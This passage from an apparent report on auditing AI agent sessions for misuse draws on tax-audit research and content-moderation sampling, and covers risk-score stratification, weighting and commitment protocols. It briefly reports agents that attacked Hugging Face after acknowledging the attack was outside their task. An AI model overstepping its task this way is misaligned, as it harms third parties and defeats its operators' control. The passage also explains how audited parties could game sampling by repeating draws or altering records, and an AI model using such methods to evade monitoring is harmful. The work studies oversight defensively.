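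The main results also describe the worst case, in which the company knows the schedule. Burnat and Davidson expect a secret draw to make evasion harder, but they did not simulate one. A rough calculation suggests it would be much harder for a company that exaggerates often. If the auditor secretly picks 4 of the 12 rounds, a company that exaggerates in any 8 rounds has a 1 in 495 chance of escaping, because all four audits would have to fall in the other 4 rounds. A company that exaggerates in just one round still has a two in three chance of escaping.

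### Sessions that the provider does not keep

Some business customers pay for services on the condition that the provider doesn't keep their data, so an audit can't later sample their activity from the provider's own records. Help Net Security's *OpenAI previews privacy-focused system for detecting AI misuse* describes one such arrangement, called Zero Data Retention, for eligible customers who connect their own software to OpenAI's models. OpenAI does not keep their requests or the model's answers after processing them, except for images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material, which it may keep for staff to review and report.

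In August 2026, OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, a system for detecting misuse by these customers. Unlike OpenAI's existing safeguards, which check each request separately, it looks for patterns across related requests, so it might detect a project whose individual steps look harmless. The content stays on computers the customer controls or, in a planned alternative, on OpenAI's computers, encrypted with keys the customer controls. When the software detects a possible risk, OpenAI receives a signal that gives the type of activity but not the content. The customer can then investigate and share details with OpenAI to appeal a decision. OpenAI planned to begin the rollout and publish a technical white paper in September 2026.

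This automated check covers all of a customer's traffic, so an actor can't escape it by picking a quiet week. It also avoids showing private work to reviewers. But OpenAI's staff can't read a sample of the sessions the software passed to find what it missed, because they have no access to the content.

The customer could open a random selection of sessions to an outside auditor. This might work well if a hospital employee were misusing an agent, since the hospital would want to know. But if the customer itself were misusing the agent, this would work badly, because it controls the records and could alter or delete them before the auditor asked. The auditor could treat a missing record as a failure, but would first need proof that the record had existed and what it had contained.

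### Proving that nobody chose the sample

A company that supplies its own records to an auditor has the same opportunity to change them. Karamuk and colleagues designed their protocol, published in November 2026, to make a company fix its records before anyone can know which ones the auditor will see. Applied to AI sessions, it would work as follows:

1. The company computes a fingerprint of each session record, a short code that would change if anyone changed the record. It mixes in a secret random number so that outsiders can't work out the contents by guessing.
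2. It signs the list of fingerprints and sends it to several independent servers, which note when it arrived.
3. A few seconds later, a public randomness beacon publishes a random value. The beacon is a network of computers that jointly produces a new value every three seconds, and no single member can predict or control it. A fixed formula turns the value and the list into a selection of sessions.
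4. The company opens the selected records. Anyone with the records and the servers' receipts can check that the fingerprints match and that the formula picks those sessions.

A server must reject a list that arrives less than a second before the random value is due. The auditor decides in advance which servers must confirm the list. The protection holds if at least one of those servers is honest and not too many of the beacon's members conspire. The list takes about 67 bytes per record, or about 670 megabytes for the invented provider's 10 million monthly sessions. Karamuk and colleagues have tested the timing rules only with servers on a local network and have not yet reported results from an actual audit.

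A company required to fix its list can still try several versions first. It can reorder the records or add a dummy one to change which records the formula selects, then show the auditor only the draw it likes best. In the example by Karamuk and colleagues, five such secret draws raise the chance of escape from 0.35 to 0.88. The company is caught only if all five draws include a bad record, which has a probability of 0.65^5, or about 0.12.

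Repeated draws weaken a larger audit in a similar way. Suppose the invented provider has 1,000 dangerous sessions and the auditor reads 30,000 sessions. A single honest draw misses every dangerous session 5% of the time. If the provider can secretly make five draws and keep the one that suits it best, the chance that the audit misses them all rises to 23%. With 20 draws, it rises to 64%. Each draw takes only seconds, so only a rule against repeats would stop the provider from making hundreds.

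Under the protocol, the auditor and the company agree in advance on a name for the audit, such as "sessions, October 2026", and each server accepts only one list under that name. The company can see the random value as soon as the beacon publishes it, so it could still abandon an unfavorable draw, blame a broken server and ask to start again under a new name. To prevent this, the auditor checks directly with the servers which list they hold. If any of them has accepted a list under the agreed name, the company must complete that audit or fail it. This means a company may also fail because a server really did break down.

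The auditor could also use a public random value to decide when to audit. It could announce a 1 in 13 chance of an audit each week, then use the first value published after the week ends to decide whether one takes place. Nobody, including the auditor's own staff, could leak the date beforehand, and everyone could check that the auditor had kept to the announced odds.

This protocol still can't detect records that the company omits from the list, but requiring lists more often would make records harder to omit. A company that submits a list once a quarter has up to three months to find and remove embarrassing sessions, while one that submits a list every hour has at most an hour.

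Checking random billing entries against the list could also reveal gaps, but only if the company hasn't altered the billing records too. If 1,000 of 10 million sessions are missing from the list, the auditor has to check about 30,000 billing entries for a 95% chance of finding a missing one, which is as many as the number of sessions in the audit itself.

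## What tax authorities learned from random and targeted audits

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), which collects US federal taxes, mostly targets its audits at returns that it expects to be wrong, so that it can recover money. It also runs a small programme of random audits, the National Research Program, to measure how much tax people fail to pay and to provide data for the models it uses to choose whom to target. The random audits missed almost all evasion through foreign bank accounts, as researchers found by checking them against other evidence, and a larger sample would hardly have helped.

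### How the IRS uses the two kinds of audit

The IRS closed 497,621 audits in fiscal year 2025 and recommended $26.8 billion in additional tax, according to *Compliance presence*, a section of its yearly data book. It collected only $6.5 billion from audits that year, down from $10.0 billion, according to CFO Brew's *IRS audit revenue fell 35% in FY 2025*, which attributes the fall largely to staff cuts.

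The chance of an audit rises steeply with income.

| Individual tax returns | Share audited |
|---|---|
| All returns, tax years 2015 to 2023 | 0.36% |
| Income of $1 million to $5 million, tax year 2021 | 0.9% |
| Income of $5 million to $10 million, tax year 2021 | 3.9% |
| Income of $10 million or more, tax year 2021 | 6.6% |

The overall rate comes from the blog Big Ideas for Small Business, which cites the same data book. Rates for recent years may turn out lower, because the IRS started 30% fewer audits of individuals in fiscal 2025 than in 2024, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *IRS Tax Revenue Surged to Record High in FY 2025*.

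The random programme is much smaller and has been shrinking. GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024) reports that it covered about 45,000 returns for tax year 2001, 12,500 to 14,200 a year from 2006 to 2015, and 4,000 for 2021. The IRS now uses AI models to help choose these returns. For 2021 it drew 1,500 from the whole population, giving every return some chance of selection, and picked another 2,500 because the models predicted that an audit would greatly change the tax owed. GAO found that the IRS had dropped its old sampling method without a plan for evaluating the new one.

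Even a few thousand random tax audits find many errors, because errors are common. Random audits for 2014 and 2015 found that about 65% of sole proprietors (people who own an unincorporated business by themselves) had under-reported their business income. An auditor who picks three at random therefore has a 96% chance of finding at least one who under-reported. The invented provider's auditor has to read 30,000 sessions for about the same chance of catching at least one of the 1,000 dangerous ones. A random sample of 4,000 sessions would contain 0.4 dangerous ones on average, far too few to train a model to select others.

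### What the random audits missed

*Tax Evasion at the Top of the Income Distribution* (Guyton, Langetieg and colleagues, 2025) pooled 105,167 random audits for tax years 2006 to 2013. The auditors found that people had not reported about 4% of their income. The unreported share was 4% to 5% for most income groups, but only 0.6% for the top 0.01% of earners. Either these top earners evaded less or the auditors missed their evasion.

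Targeted audits point to the second explanation. Each year, the IRS audited about 17% of the top 0.01% and recommended $967 million in additional tax. Even if everyone it didn't audit had paid in full, the group would have evaded at least 1.2% of the tax it owed. The estimate from random audits was below 0.05%. Guyton and colleagues acknowledge that sampling variation could account for the difference, but they say the random estimate is precise enough to rule out the possibility that targeted audits found half or more of the group's evasion.

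Better evidence comes from people who later admitted to hiding money abroad. In 2008 the US government began a crackdown in which foreign banks turned over records of Americans' concealed accounts. The government then let evaders come forward and pay penalties without criminal prosecution. Guyton and colleagues looked up which of these people the random programme had audited earlier. The auditors had checked whether 98 of them were reporting foreign accounts as the law requires, and had flagged fewer than 5. Another 41 people first reported an account in a tax haven during the crackdown, and the auditors had flagged fewer than 5 of them as well.

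These numbers are small, and they understate how often auditors found hidden accounts. Someone caught by a random audit would already have stopped hiding the account, so would not appear among those who came forward later. Guyton and colleagues therefore also checked the whole random sample. Auditors flagged unreported accounts far less often than would be expected from the lists of likely evaders, which include nearly 7% of the top 0.01% of earners.

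Auditors doing random audits also missed evasion through private businesses whose profits are taxed on their owners' returns, because they checked the owner's return but seldom the business's own. When the IRS audited 4,515 such businesses at random for 2003 and 2004, it found they had left out 19.5% of their net income. For large businesses with owners in the top 0.1%, the figure was about 5%. But rich owners of large businesses were also the most likely to join an insurance scheme that the IRS considers abusive, so these audits may have missed some evasion too.

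### How large the gap is, and what critics say

No random sample covers these kinds of evasion fully, so Guyton and colleagues estimated the missing amounts under three sets of assumptions.

| | Random audits alone | Low estimate | Main estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the top 1%'s income that goes unreported | 2.3% | 5.6% | 9.2% | 14.9% |
| Top 1%'s share of all unreported income | 11.4% | 20.7% | 33.0% | 44.2% |

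The corrections raise total unreported income by only 11% to 29%, but the top 1%'s share of it nearly doubles or rises even more. The random audits were therefore a better guide to the total than to who was responsible. An audit of AI sessions could similarly give a fair estimate of all rule-breaking but miss the few most skilled actors.

The economists Gerald Auten and David Splinter attribute a smaller share of unreported income, about 18%, to the top 1%, and argue that audit data support their method. Guyton and colleagues put the share at 22% to 39% once they include ordinary evasion that auditors could have found but didn't. They think the lower figure probably leaves out foreign accounts and private businesses. Iselin and Reck (2024), in *Comment on "Income Inequality in the United States"*, trace much of the disagreement to assumptions about evasion that random audits did not detect,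 so more audits of the same kind would not settle it. This undetected evasion makes up about two-thirds of the estimated total.

In the first version of the paper, Guyton, Langetieg and colleagues (2021) estimated that the top 1% left more than 20% of their income unreported. The comparable main estimate in the 2025 version is about 17%. There is good evidence that random audits missed evasion at the top, but estimates of the amount depend heavily on assumptions.

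Some of the disagreement is about what counts as evasion. Taxpayers in the top 0.01% dispute more than half of the additional tax that auditors recommend, compared with 10% to 20% for the bottom 90%. Skilled users of AI agents may likewise keep to requests that don't clearly meet the audit's written definition of dangerous use.

### Too few cases, or auditors who don't recognise them

A random audit can miss rare evasion because the sample contains too few cases or because auditors don't recognise the cases it contains. A simple random sample of 105,167 taxpayers would have included only about ten from the top 0.01%, and probably at most one of them would have been on the lists of likely evaders. The IRS avoided this problem by sampling more high earners, so that 12,003 of the audits covered the top 1%. The audits therefore missed evasion mainly because auditors didn't recognise it.

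If auditors recognised at most 4 of the 98 people who later came forward, their sensitivity to this kind of evasion was about 4%. A sample would then have to be about 25 times as large to give the same chance of detection, so the invented provider's auditor would need about 750,000 sessions instead of 30,000 to catch one of 1,000. Even that many would be enough only if another auditor might have noticed what the first one missed. If the only evidence is in a foreign bank's records, more auditors will not find it in the tax return. One of the IRS's most effective tools in the crackdown was a court order to obtain records, which was available only for evasion that it could not detect otherwise.

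The IRS tries to correct for what its auditors miss. It compares auditors who handle similar returns, estimates what a hypothetical best auditor would have found, and raises the totals to match. GAO reports that for tax years 2014 to 2016, this raised the estimate of tax lost through individuals' under-reporting from $145 billion to $278 billion a year. On these figures, auditors found about half of what the best auditor would have. But the method can't correct for evasion that the best auditor would also miss. In an IRS pilot, specialists in very wealthy taxpayers and the programme's usual examiners looked at the same returns, all with incomes above $30 million, and generally identified different problems.

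An AI provider could hardly compare reviewers this way, because the IRS method generally needs each auditor to have handled at least 15 returns with the same kind of income. A sample of 30,000 sessions with three dangerous ones contains far too few cases. The provider could more easily copy the check on people who later came forward. Whenever a complaint or police inquiry leads it to confirm misuse, it could look up whether reviewers had read any of the sessions and what they decided. If it reads 3% of sessions and later confirms 1,000 dangerous ones, reviewers will have read about 30 of them. Their decisions on those sessions would measure their sensitivity to real disguises, which planted cases can't fully do. The provider should also count the cases the audit caught, or it will underestimate that sensitivity.

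It could also compare random and targeted results, as Guyton and colleagues did. Suppose reviewers read 295,000 random sessions and find no dangerous ones, which suggests the month had fewer than 100. If investigators following up complaints confirm 300 dangerous sessions in the same month, the random sample should have contained about nine of them. The reviewers probably read those sessions and judged them harmless.

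### An experiment with audits and threats

Tax audits are meant to find evasion, but the prospect of an audit may also make people more honest. Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, tested this in Denmark with a representative sample of over 40,000 people who filed tax returns. The tax authority thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half and did not audit the other half. The following year, it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups. Because the audits and letters were assigned at random, later differences in what people reported were probably due to them.

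The audits showed that people evaded tax on 0.3% of the income that a third party, such as an employer or bank, had reported to the government, and on 37% of the income that only they reported. Third parties reported 95% of all income, so Kleven and colleagues found little evasion overall, about 2% of income on these figures. The threat letters made people report more of the income that only they could report. Kleven and colleagues report that the effect was larger when the letter stated a higher chance of an audit.

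NBER's *Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark* attributes the low evasion more to third-party reports than to moral reluctance to cheat. US data fit this explanation. According to GAO, taxpayers misreport about 1% of income when third parties report it in detail and the employer withholds tax, but about 55% when there is little or no such reporting.

The American crackdown on foreign accounts provides later evidence, though it was not a randomised experiment. A 2020 study by Johannesen and others, cited by Guyton and colleagues, found that the first wave of enforcement caused a large increase in the reporting of foreign accounts. More than 50,000 taxpayers joined the disclosure programme between 2009 and 2015. Random audits had almost never caught such people, so they probably came forward because they feared their banks would hand over records.

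### When the threat of an audit is enough

Economists usually analyse these decisions with a model that Michael Allingham and Agnar Sandmo published in 1972, in which a person weighs the tax saved by cheating against the risk of a penalty. In its simplest form, which ignores how people feel about risk, an audit deters someone if:

chance of being caught × total loss if caught > gain from cheating

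The total loss includes giving back the gain. If someone can evade $1,000 and has a 1% chance of being caught, the total loss must exceed $100,000, made up of the $1,000 in unpaid tax and a fine of more than $99,000. Karamuk and colleagues give the same rule but count the fine separately from the lost gain.

Real fines are rarely that large. If the fine equals the tax evaded, a person who is caught pays twice what they tried to save, so evasion loses money on average only if the chance of being caught exceeds 50%. The IRS audits 0.36% of individual returns, yet GAO reports that Americans pay about 85% of the tax they owe voluntarily and on time. A large part of the explanation is that the IRS can also catch evasion without an audit, by comparing returns with reports from employers and banks. In fiscal 2025 it closed 987,460 cases that began with a mismatch, almost twice the number of audits.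 People who hide their wages are very likely to be caught this way.

About 28% of sole proprietors reported their business income correctly, even though third parties report little of it and, by a simple calculation, many of the proprietors stood to gain by cheating. Some may overestimate the chance of an audit, and others may think cheating is wrong. An auditor shouldn't expect the same honesty from people who have already decided to commit fraud or break into a company.

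Guyton and colleagues extend the model by letting people pay a fixed cost to make their evasion harder to detect. Suppose a scheme costs $50,000 and cuts the chance of being caught from 10% to 1%, and anyone caught loses twice the amount they evaded. The scheme lowers the expected loss from 20% of that amount to 2%, so it is worth buying for anyone who evades more than about $280,000. If the IRS doubles its audits and both chances of being caught double, the threshold falls to about $140,000. More audits can therefore lead more people to hide their evasion better, unless auditors also learn to recognise the schemes.

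The same may be true of AI misuse. A petty fraudster may not bother to invent a convincing cover story for every session, but a state-sponsored hacking group can spread that effort over many targets. A provider that reads more sessions without making its reviewers better at spotting disguised misuse may mostly deter the less serious actors.

### Deterring the misuse of AI agents

Suppose the invented provider reads a random 1% of its sessions. The table shows how large the total loss must be, as a multiple of what the actor gains from the whole project.

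| Dangerous sessions in the project | Chance of being caught, perfect reviewers | Loss needed | Chance of being caught, 50% sensitivity | Loss needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 100 times the gain | 0.5% | 200 times the gain |
| 20 | 18% | 5.5 times | 9.5% | 10.5 times |
| 50 | 39% | 2.5 times | 22% | 4.5 times |

These multiples look achievable for long projects, but the provider's usual penalty is to close the account. A fraudster who makes $10,000 from a project and can replace the account for $200 won't be deterred even if detection after the fraud is certain. No sampling fraction can make up for a penalty smaller than the gain. Vedomosti's report on middlemen who keep replacing blocked Claude accounts suggests that this penalty is already small for some users. Losing an account is a much larger penalty for a company whose staff depend on the agent, so a 1% audit might well deter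 it from a minor breach.

The tax model also assumes that the authority can take back the gain, which is often impossible with AI misuse. A thief who has sold stolen data, for example, keeps the money unless the police or a court can recover it. An audit that catches a project halfway through is therefore more useful than one that finds it afterwards, because it can also prevent the gain.

Anonymous users can lose only what they have attached to the account. A provider could require a deposit, but for a 20-session project that brings in $1,000, the deposit would have to exceed $5,500 even with perfect reviewers. Many honest users couldn't afford that. Identifying users makes larger penalties possible, including prosecution, which is a good argument for doing so in high-stakes cases.

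Some actors don't want money. Someone planning a violent attack may not care about punishment afterwards, and a government may protect its own hackers from prosecution. A larger penalty would do little to deter such people, so an audit is useful mainly if it finds the plan in time to stop it.

When an agent oversteps its instructions, closing the customer's account punishes someone who may have done nothing wrong. There is also little reason to expect an agent to weigh a fine as a taxpayer would. The agents that attacked Hugging Face went ahead even after acknowledging that the attack was outside their task. A penalty could still influence the company that trains or runs the agent, which can change the agent's training or restrict its actions. The deterrence condition then applies to what the company gains by skipping these precautions.

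### What carries over from taxation

AI auditors can divide the work as the IRS does, using a random sample to estimate what is happening across all traffic and targeted reviews to find more cases. They can also use each method to check the other. But the tax system has advantages that make a low audit rate more effective there than it would be for AI.

A tax authority knows who each taxpayer is, so it can charge the right person when it finds unpaid tax, and that person can't escape the debt by opening a new account. Taxpayers also file every year, so someone who cheats repeatedly risks an audit each time. The IRS has several years to examine each return. An AI provider that deletes sessions after 30 days has much less time to examine them, and its users can leave after a single project.

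The greatest difference between tax audits and audits of AI use is that employers and banks report people's income whether or not anyone suspects cheating. Nobody outside the provider routinely reports what an AI agent has done. A bank may report a fraud, or a company may report a break-in, but usually only after the harm and only if the victim notices it.

Websites and software services could supply something closer to wage records by sending the provider a log of each agent's actions. The provider could compare these logs with its own session records to help expose faked entries like those METR found, but it could not tell from a matching log whether the user meant harm. The logs would also give the provider information about every user, including the great majority whose sessions a random audit never reads. Denmark's low evasion depends on a similar loss of privacy, since the government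 receives reports on 95% of income.

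## Combining random sampling with risk scores

An auditor can find more dangerous sessions with the same amount of reading by using risk scores from a provider's classifiers. Anthropic and OpenAI both run classifiers, and a session that a good classifier scores as risky is far more likely to be dangerous than other sessions. A purely random sample doesn't use this information.

Suppose 100 of the invented provider's 10 million monthly sessions are dangerous. A classifier flags 10,000 sessions, including 90 of the dangerous ones. The auditor treats flagged and unflagged sessions as separate strata and draws a random sample from each. Assume that reviewers make no mistakes.

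| Stratum | Sessions | Dangerous | Sessions read | Average number found | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 10,000 | 90 | 1,000 | 9 | 99.99% |
| Unflagged | 9.99 million | 10 | 30,000 | 0.03 | 3% |

Reading about 330 flagged sessions would give reviewers a 95% chance of catching at least one dangerous session, compared with 295,000 sessions drawn at random from all traffic. Reviewing flagged sessions also intrudes on fewer people, since reviewers read about 110 harmless sessions for every dangerous one they find, compared with about 100,000 in a simple random sample.

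These gains apply only to actors whose sessions the classifier flags. If it flags 20 sessions from one person, reviewers have an 88% chance of reading at least one of them. If it flags none of the 20, the chance is 6%, about the same as without a classifier.

### What a clean sample of unflagged sessions shows

The auditor in this example doesn't know that the classifier missed ten dangerous sessions. The 30,000 unflagged sessions the auditor samples will probably all be harmless. By the rule of three, that result would show only that the classifier missed fewer than about 1,000 dangerous sessions.

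Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that reading more flagged sessions can't lower this limit, so the auditor has to read some unflagged ones. Two months could have identical flagged sessions, with every unflagged session harmless in one month and dangerous in the other. An auditor who reads only flagged sessions sees the same records in both months, so any limit that holds for both must allow for 9.99 million missed dangerous sessions.

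How much auditors can prove about a filter by reading samples depends on how common the target is. In an example by Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, a filter selects 30,000 of 100,000 sentences as possibly relevant to a topic. Auditors read 300 of the other 70,000 and find nothing relevant, which implies that the filter missed at most 853. They also read 500 of the selected sentences and find 100 relevant ones, which implies that it caught at least 4,983. Together, these bounds show with 95% confidence that the filter caught at least 85% of all relevant sentences.

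The same reasoning gives a much weaker result for rare misuse. Even if reviewers read all 10,000 flagged sessions and confirm 90 dangerous ones, the classifier may have missed almost 1,000 others. The auditor can claim only that the classifier caught at least 8% of the dangerous sessions, although the true figure is 90%.

To show that the classifier missed fewer than ten dangerous sessions, the auditor would have to read about 2.59 million unflagged sessions and find nothing dangerous. The auditor would have to read practically as many without a classifier, because flagging 10,000 sessions removes only 0.1% of the traffic from the search. A filter that selects more items saves more reading. If it selected 80% of them, auditors could establish the same limit on missed items by reading one-fifth as many as they would need from the whole collection.

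In the sentence example, finding even one relevant sentence among the 300 raises the limit from 853 to 1,287, and finding two raises it to 1,668.

### Weighting the results

An auditor who reads a larger fraction of high-risk sessions will find a higher share of dangerous sessions in the sample than there is in all traffic. To correct for this, the auditor weights each sampled session by one divided by its chance of selection. For example, if reviewers read half of the sessions with high risk scores and a tenth of the others, each high-scoring session they read counts as two sessions and each of the others counts as ten.

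| Score | Sessions | Read | Weight | Dangerous sessions found | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 100 | 50 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Low | 900 | 90 | 10 | 1 | 10 |

The weighted estimate is 18 dangerous sessions, or 1.8%. Without the weights, the auditor would divide the 5 dangerous sessions found by the 140 sessions read and get 3.6%, about twice as high.

The weighted estimate is unbiased, meaning it would be right on average over many draws. A dangerous session with a low score has a 1 in 10 chance of selection and counts as ten if selected, so on average it counts as one. This works even if the scores are poor, as long as every session has a known, nonzero chance of selection.

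But an unbiased estimate can still be too low most of the time. In the central example, each flagged session has a weight of 10 and each unflagged one a weight of 333. About 97 audits in 100 find no dangerous sessions among the unflagged ones and give an estimate of around 90. The other three find one and give an estimate of around 420. The estimates average 100, but almost no single audit accounts properly for the ten dangerous sessions that were not flagged. This method is still better than a simple random sample of 31,000 sessions, which would contain no dangerous sessions 73% of the time and so give an estimate of zero.

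### Letting the chance rise with the score

An auditor can give each session its own chance of selection, which rises with its risk score, instead of dividing sessions into two strata. YouTube used this method to estimate how many videos break each of its rules. Simple random samples often contained no videos that broke the rarer rules (Liu, 2019, *Estimating the prevalence of rare events*, Unofficial Google Data Science blog).

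To estimate the rate of dangerous sessions most precisely, an auditor should select each session with a probability proportional to the square root of its risk. Let *g* be the share of sessions with a given score that are dangerous, and *q* the chance that a session with that score is selected. When danger is rare, the variance of the estimate grows with the sum of *g*/*q* over all sessions. One more reading reduces that sum by an amount proportional to *g*/*q*², so for a fixed number of readings the sum is smallest when *g*/*q*² is the same at every score. This makes *q* proportional to √*g*. For example, a session that is 100 times as likely to be dangerous should be 10 times as likely to be read.

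In the central example, a flagged session is about 9,000 times as likely to be dangerous as an unflagged one, so its chance of selection should be about 95 times as high. With a budget of 31,000 sessions, the auditor would read about 2,700 flagged sessions and 28,300 unflagged ones. Most of the sessions read are unflagged because they account for most of the uncertainty about the total number of dangerous sessions.

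To apply the rule, the auditor has to know what level of risk each score represents. Liu warns that a classifier's score is often not a true probability, because developers train classifiers on data that includes extra bad examples. YouTube could estimate the risk from past reviews instead, but if past reviewers found nothing bad among the lowest scores, the estimated risk there would be zero and the rule would never sample those videos again. People who violate YouTube's policies may also learn to make videos that get low scores.

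Liu's remedy is to choose part of the sample, usually 10% to 50%, without using the scores. This also limits how much any one find can distort the estimate. If that part is 10% of the sample, no item can have more than ten times its weight in an ordinary random sample of the same size.

The stated uncertainty can also be wrong. In one of Liu's simulations with 1,000 reviews, when the low-risk group contained no bad items, the usual formula's standard error was on average 40% too small. YouTube used a more cautious confidence interval and still narrowed it by over 30%, while more than tripling the number of violating videos in its samples.

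### Pinterest's system

Pinterest, an image-sharing website, has combined this kind of sampling with automated reading. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026), written by Pinterest staff, describes a system that had run daily for over a year. The system estimates the share of views that go to content breaking a given rule.

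The system works in four steps:

1. Multiply each item's number of views that day by its risk score plus a small constant. The constant ensures that even an item with a score near zero can be selected. Items without a score get a typical one.
2. Draw a random sample in which an item's chance of selection is proportional to the result.
3. Have a language model compare each selected item with the written rule and return a label and a short reason.
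4. Weight the labels by the chances of selection to estimate the share of views, with a confidence interval.

When Pinterest used risk scores in sampling, violating items in three policy areas were 6.0, 10.8 and 11.4 times as common in the sample as when it sampled by views alone. If the invented provider's auditor could make dangerous sessions ten times as common in its sample, it would need about 30,000 sessions instead of 295,000 for a 95% chance of catching at least one of the 100 dangerous ones. The increase would again come from dangerous sessions with high risk scores.

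Relying too heavily on the scores makes the estimate less precise. Dobi and colleagues simulated 10,000 draws from 300,000 items, of which 0.5% broke the rules. Using the scores narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%. Raising the scores to the fourth power made violating items a fifth of the sample, but the interval became 2.9 times as wide as with the ordinary scores because a few selected items had such large weights that they dominated every estimate.

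They also simulated a classifier that had become worse at telling good items from bad. The average estimate stayed within 0.3% of the true value, but the confidence interval widened by 27% with moderate deterioration and 63% with severe deterioration. Weighting therefore keeps the estimate accurate on average when the score is bad, but the audit still finds fewer bad items than it would with a good score.

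Weighting doesn't correct wrong labels. If the true rate is θ, the labeller's sensitivity is *r* and its false positive rate is *f*, the measured rate is:

*r*θ + *f*(1 − θ)

Suppose 0.1% of views are violating, and the model recognises 90% of violations (*r*) and wrongly marks 0.1% of harmless items as violations (*f*). The measured rate is then 0.19%, nearly twice the true rate. An auditor who knows *r* and *f* can recover the true rate by subtracting *f* from the measured rate and dividing the result by *r* − *f*.

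This correction is impractical for much rarer misuse. With 100 dangerous sessions in 10 million and the same error rates, a model that read everything would mark 90 dangerous sessions and 10,000 harmless ones. To estimate the number of dangerous sessions to within even 100 either way, the auditor would have to measure the false positive rate on about 47 million sessions known to be harmless. Having people check every session the model marks is much easier.

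Before Pinterest uses the model for a new rule, staff compare its labels with the majority vote of three human reviewers. Afterwards, people relabel a random part of the daily sample, and experts maintain a separate test set. If the measured rate jumps, the system labels the same items again and experts examine those that affected the estimate most. These checks matter because models vary in sensitivity. In one policy area, individual models ranged from 14 percentage points less sensitive than a single trained reviewer to 4 points more sensitive.

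Pinterest keeps its actual violation rates secret, so outsiders can't check its estimates. Its results also may not apply to AI sessions, because its violations are probably much more common than serious AI misuse. A rough calculation from the changes that Pinterest can detect suggests that even the rarest of the three kinds of violation makes up at least 1 in 2,000 views, about 50 times the rate of 100 dangerous sessions in 10 million.

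### Widening the audit after a find

An auditor can also start with a small sample and read more only if it contains something dangerous. For example, reviewers could read 1,000 flagged sessions and go on to the other 9,000 only if they find a dangerous one. In the central example, they would almost always continue. In a month with no dangerous sessions, they would stop after 1,000. But if only ten of the flagged sessions were dangerous, reviewers would have a 35% chance of finding none in the first 1,000 and stopping too soon.

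After finding a dangerous session, reviewers can also read similar sessions, such as others from the same account or with the same target. These extra sessions help to catch an actor but can badly distort an estimate of the number of dangerous sessions. Suppose the 100 dangerous sessions are in five accounts with 20 each. Reviewers find one in a random 1% sample, then find the other 19 by reading the rest of that account. If the auditor gives all 20 a weight of 100, the estimate is 2,000. Only the session from the original sample should count, which gives an estimate of 100.

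Alternatively, the auditor can count every dangerous session in a discovered account and divide by the chance of discovering that account. A 1% sample has an 18% chance of including at least one session from an account with 20 dangerous sessions, so each of those sessions gets a weight of about 5.5, and the estimate is 110. This method is also unbiased, provided the follow-up finds every dangerous session in the account.

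If the auditor finds dangerous use in an unflagged session, the provider may improve the classifier. According to Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, the auditor then needs a new random sample to test the new version. Otherwise, the provider could add a rule that catches the one session the auditor found, test the classifier on the old sample, and report that it now misses nothing. The old sample can still help the provider design the classifier, but it no longer gives a valid limit on how much the classifier misses.

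### Splitting the budget

The best split of readings between flagged and unflagged sessions depends on whether the auditor most wants to catch cases or to put an upper bound on how many the classifier missed. The table shows several ways to divide 31,000 readings in the central example.

| Flagged sessions read | Unflagged sessions read | Average number of dangerous flagged sessions found | Limit on missed sessions if the unflagged sample is clean | Chance of finding any of the ten missed |
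|---|---|---|---|---|
| 330 | 30,670 | 3 | 980 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 30,000 | 9 | 1,000 | 3.0% |
| 5,000 | 26,000 | 45 | 1,150 | 2.6% |
| 10,000 | 21,000 | 90 | 1,430 | 2.1% |

Reading all the flagged sessions finds ten times as many dangerous ones as reading 1,000 of them, and raises the limit only from about 1,000 to 1,430. This seems clearly better for an auditor who wants to stop misuse. If the limit has to be 1,000 or lower, the auditor should first set aside 30,000 readings for unflagged sessions and use the rest on flagged ones.

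The unflagged sample is worth keeping even though it finds little, because it can catch misuse that the classifier misses. Suppose a new kind of fraud produces 1,000 sessions a month and the classifier flags none of them, so reading flagged sessions can't reveal it. Reading 21,000 unflagged sessions gives an 88% chance of catching at least one of the fraudulent sessions.

Tax authorities face a similar choice between targeted audits, which recover more money, and random audits, which give better estimates of unpaid tax. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (2022), by researchers from Stanford and the IRS, examines whether one method can do both. It treats audit selection as a bandit problem, in which an algorithm repeatedly chooses what to examine and learns from the results. In tests on past audit data, the method found comparable amounts of money and kept the estimate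 of unpaid tax unbiased, but with more variance, a trade-off the IRS could adjust.

The research also found that methods aimed more at revenue tended to audit fewer people whose returns needed no change. This spares honest taxpayers, and targeting would similarly spare harmless AI users. But the IRS gets a useful result from many of its audits, so its algorithm has plenty of data to learn from. An auditor who finds nine dangerous sessions a month would learn slowly, and would probably do better to fix the split between random and targeted audits in advance and review it after several months.

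### Automated review of every session

A classifier that scores every session is already a form of full automated screening. In the central example, 9,910 of the 10,000 flagged sessions are harmless. If the provider closed an account after every flag, it could punish thousands of innocent customers to stop 90 dangerous sessions. So people still have to read flagged sessions before the provider acts on them.

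A provider could also have a language model read every session in full. Pinterest reports that its model labels over a million items a day, about 100 times as many as human reviewers, and cuts the cost per label by about 95%. At that speed, the invented provider could screen a month's sessions in ten days, but Pinterest's items are mostly short, while an agent session can be very long. Reading all 10 million sessions would cost $100,000 a month at one cent each, or $3 billion at the roughly $300 per transcript that METR spent on the Hugging Face investigation. A cheap classifier could choose the sessions for a more expensive model to read, but that model would not read any dangerous sessions the classifier missed.

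Screening every session with a model ensures that no dangerous session goes unread, but an actor whose disguise the model always misses can still run any number of sessions without being flagged.

A language model could instead read a large random sample of the sessions that the classifier passed. Suppose it reads 3 million of them with a false positive rate of 0.1%, and people check the roughly 3,000 that it marks. If the model recognises 80% of the dangerous sessions it reads, the chance of finding at least one of the ten is 94%, compared with 3% when people read 30,000 sessions. If it recognises only 10%, the chance is 26%. The 10% rate may be more realistic, because the classifier has already missed these sessions. The auditor can measure the model's rate by planting dangerous sessions that got past the classifier.

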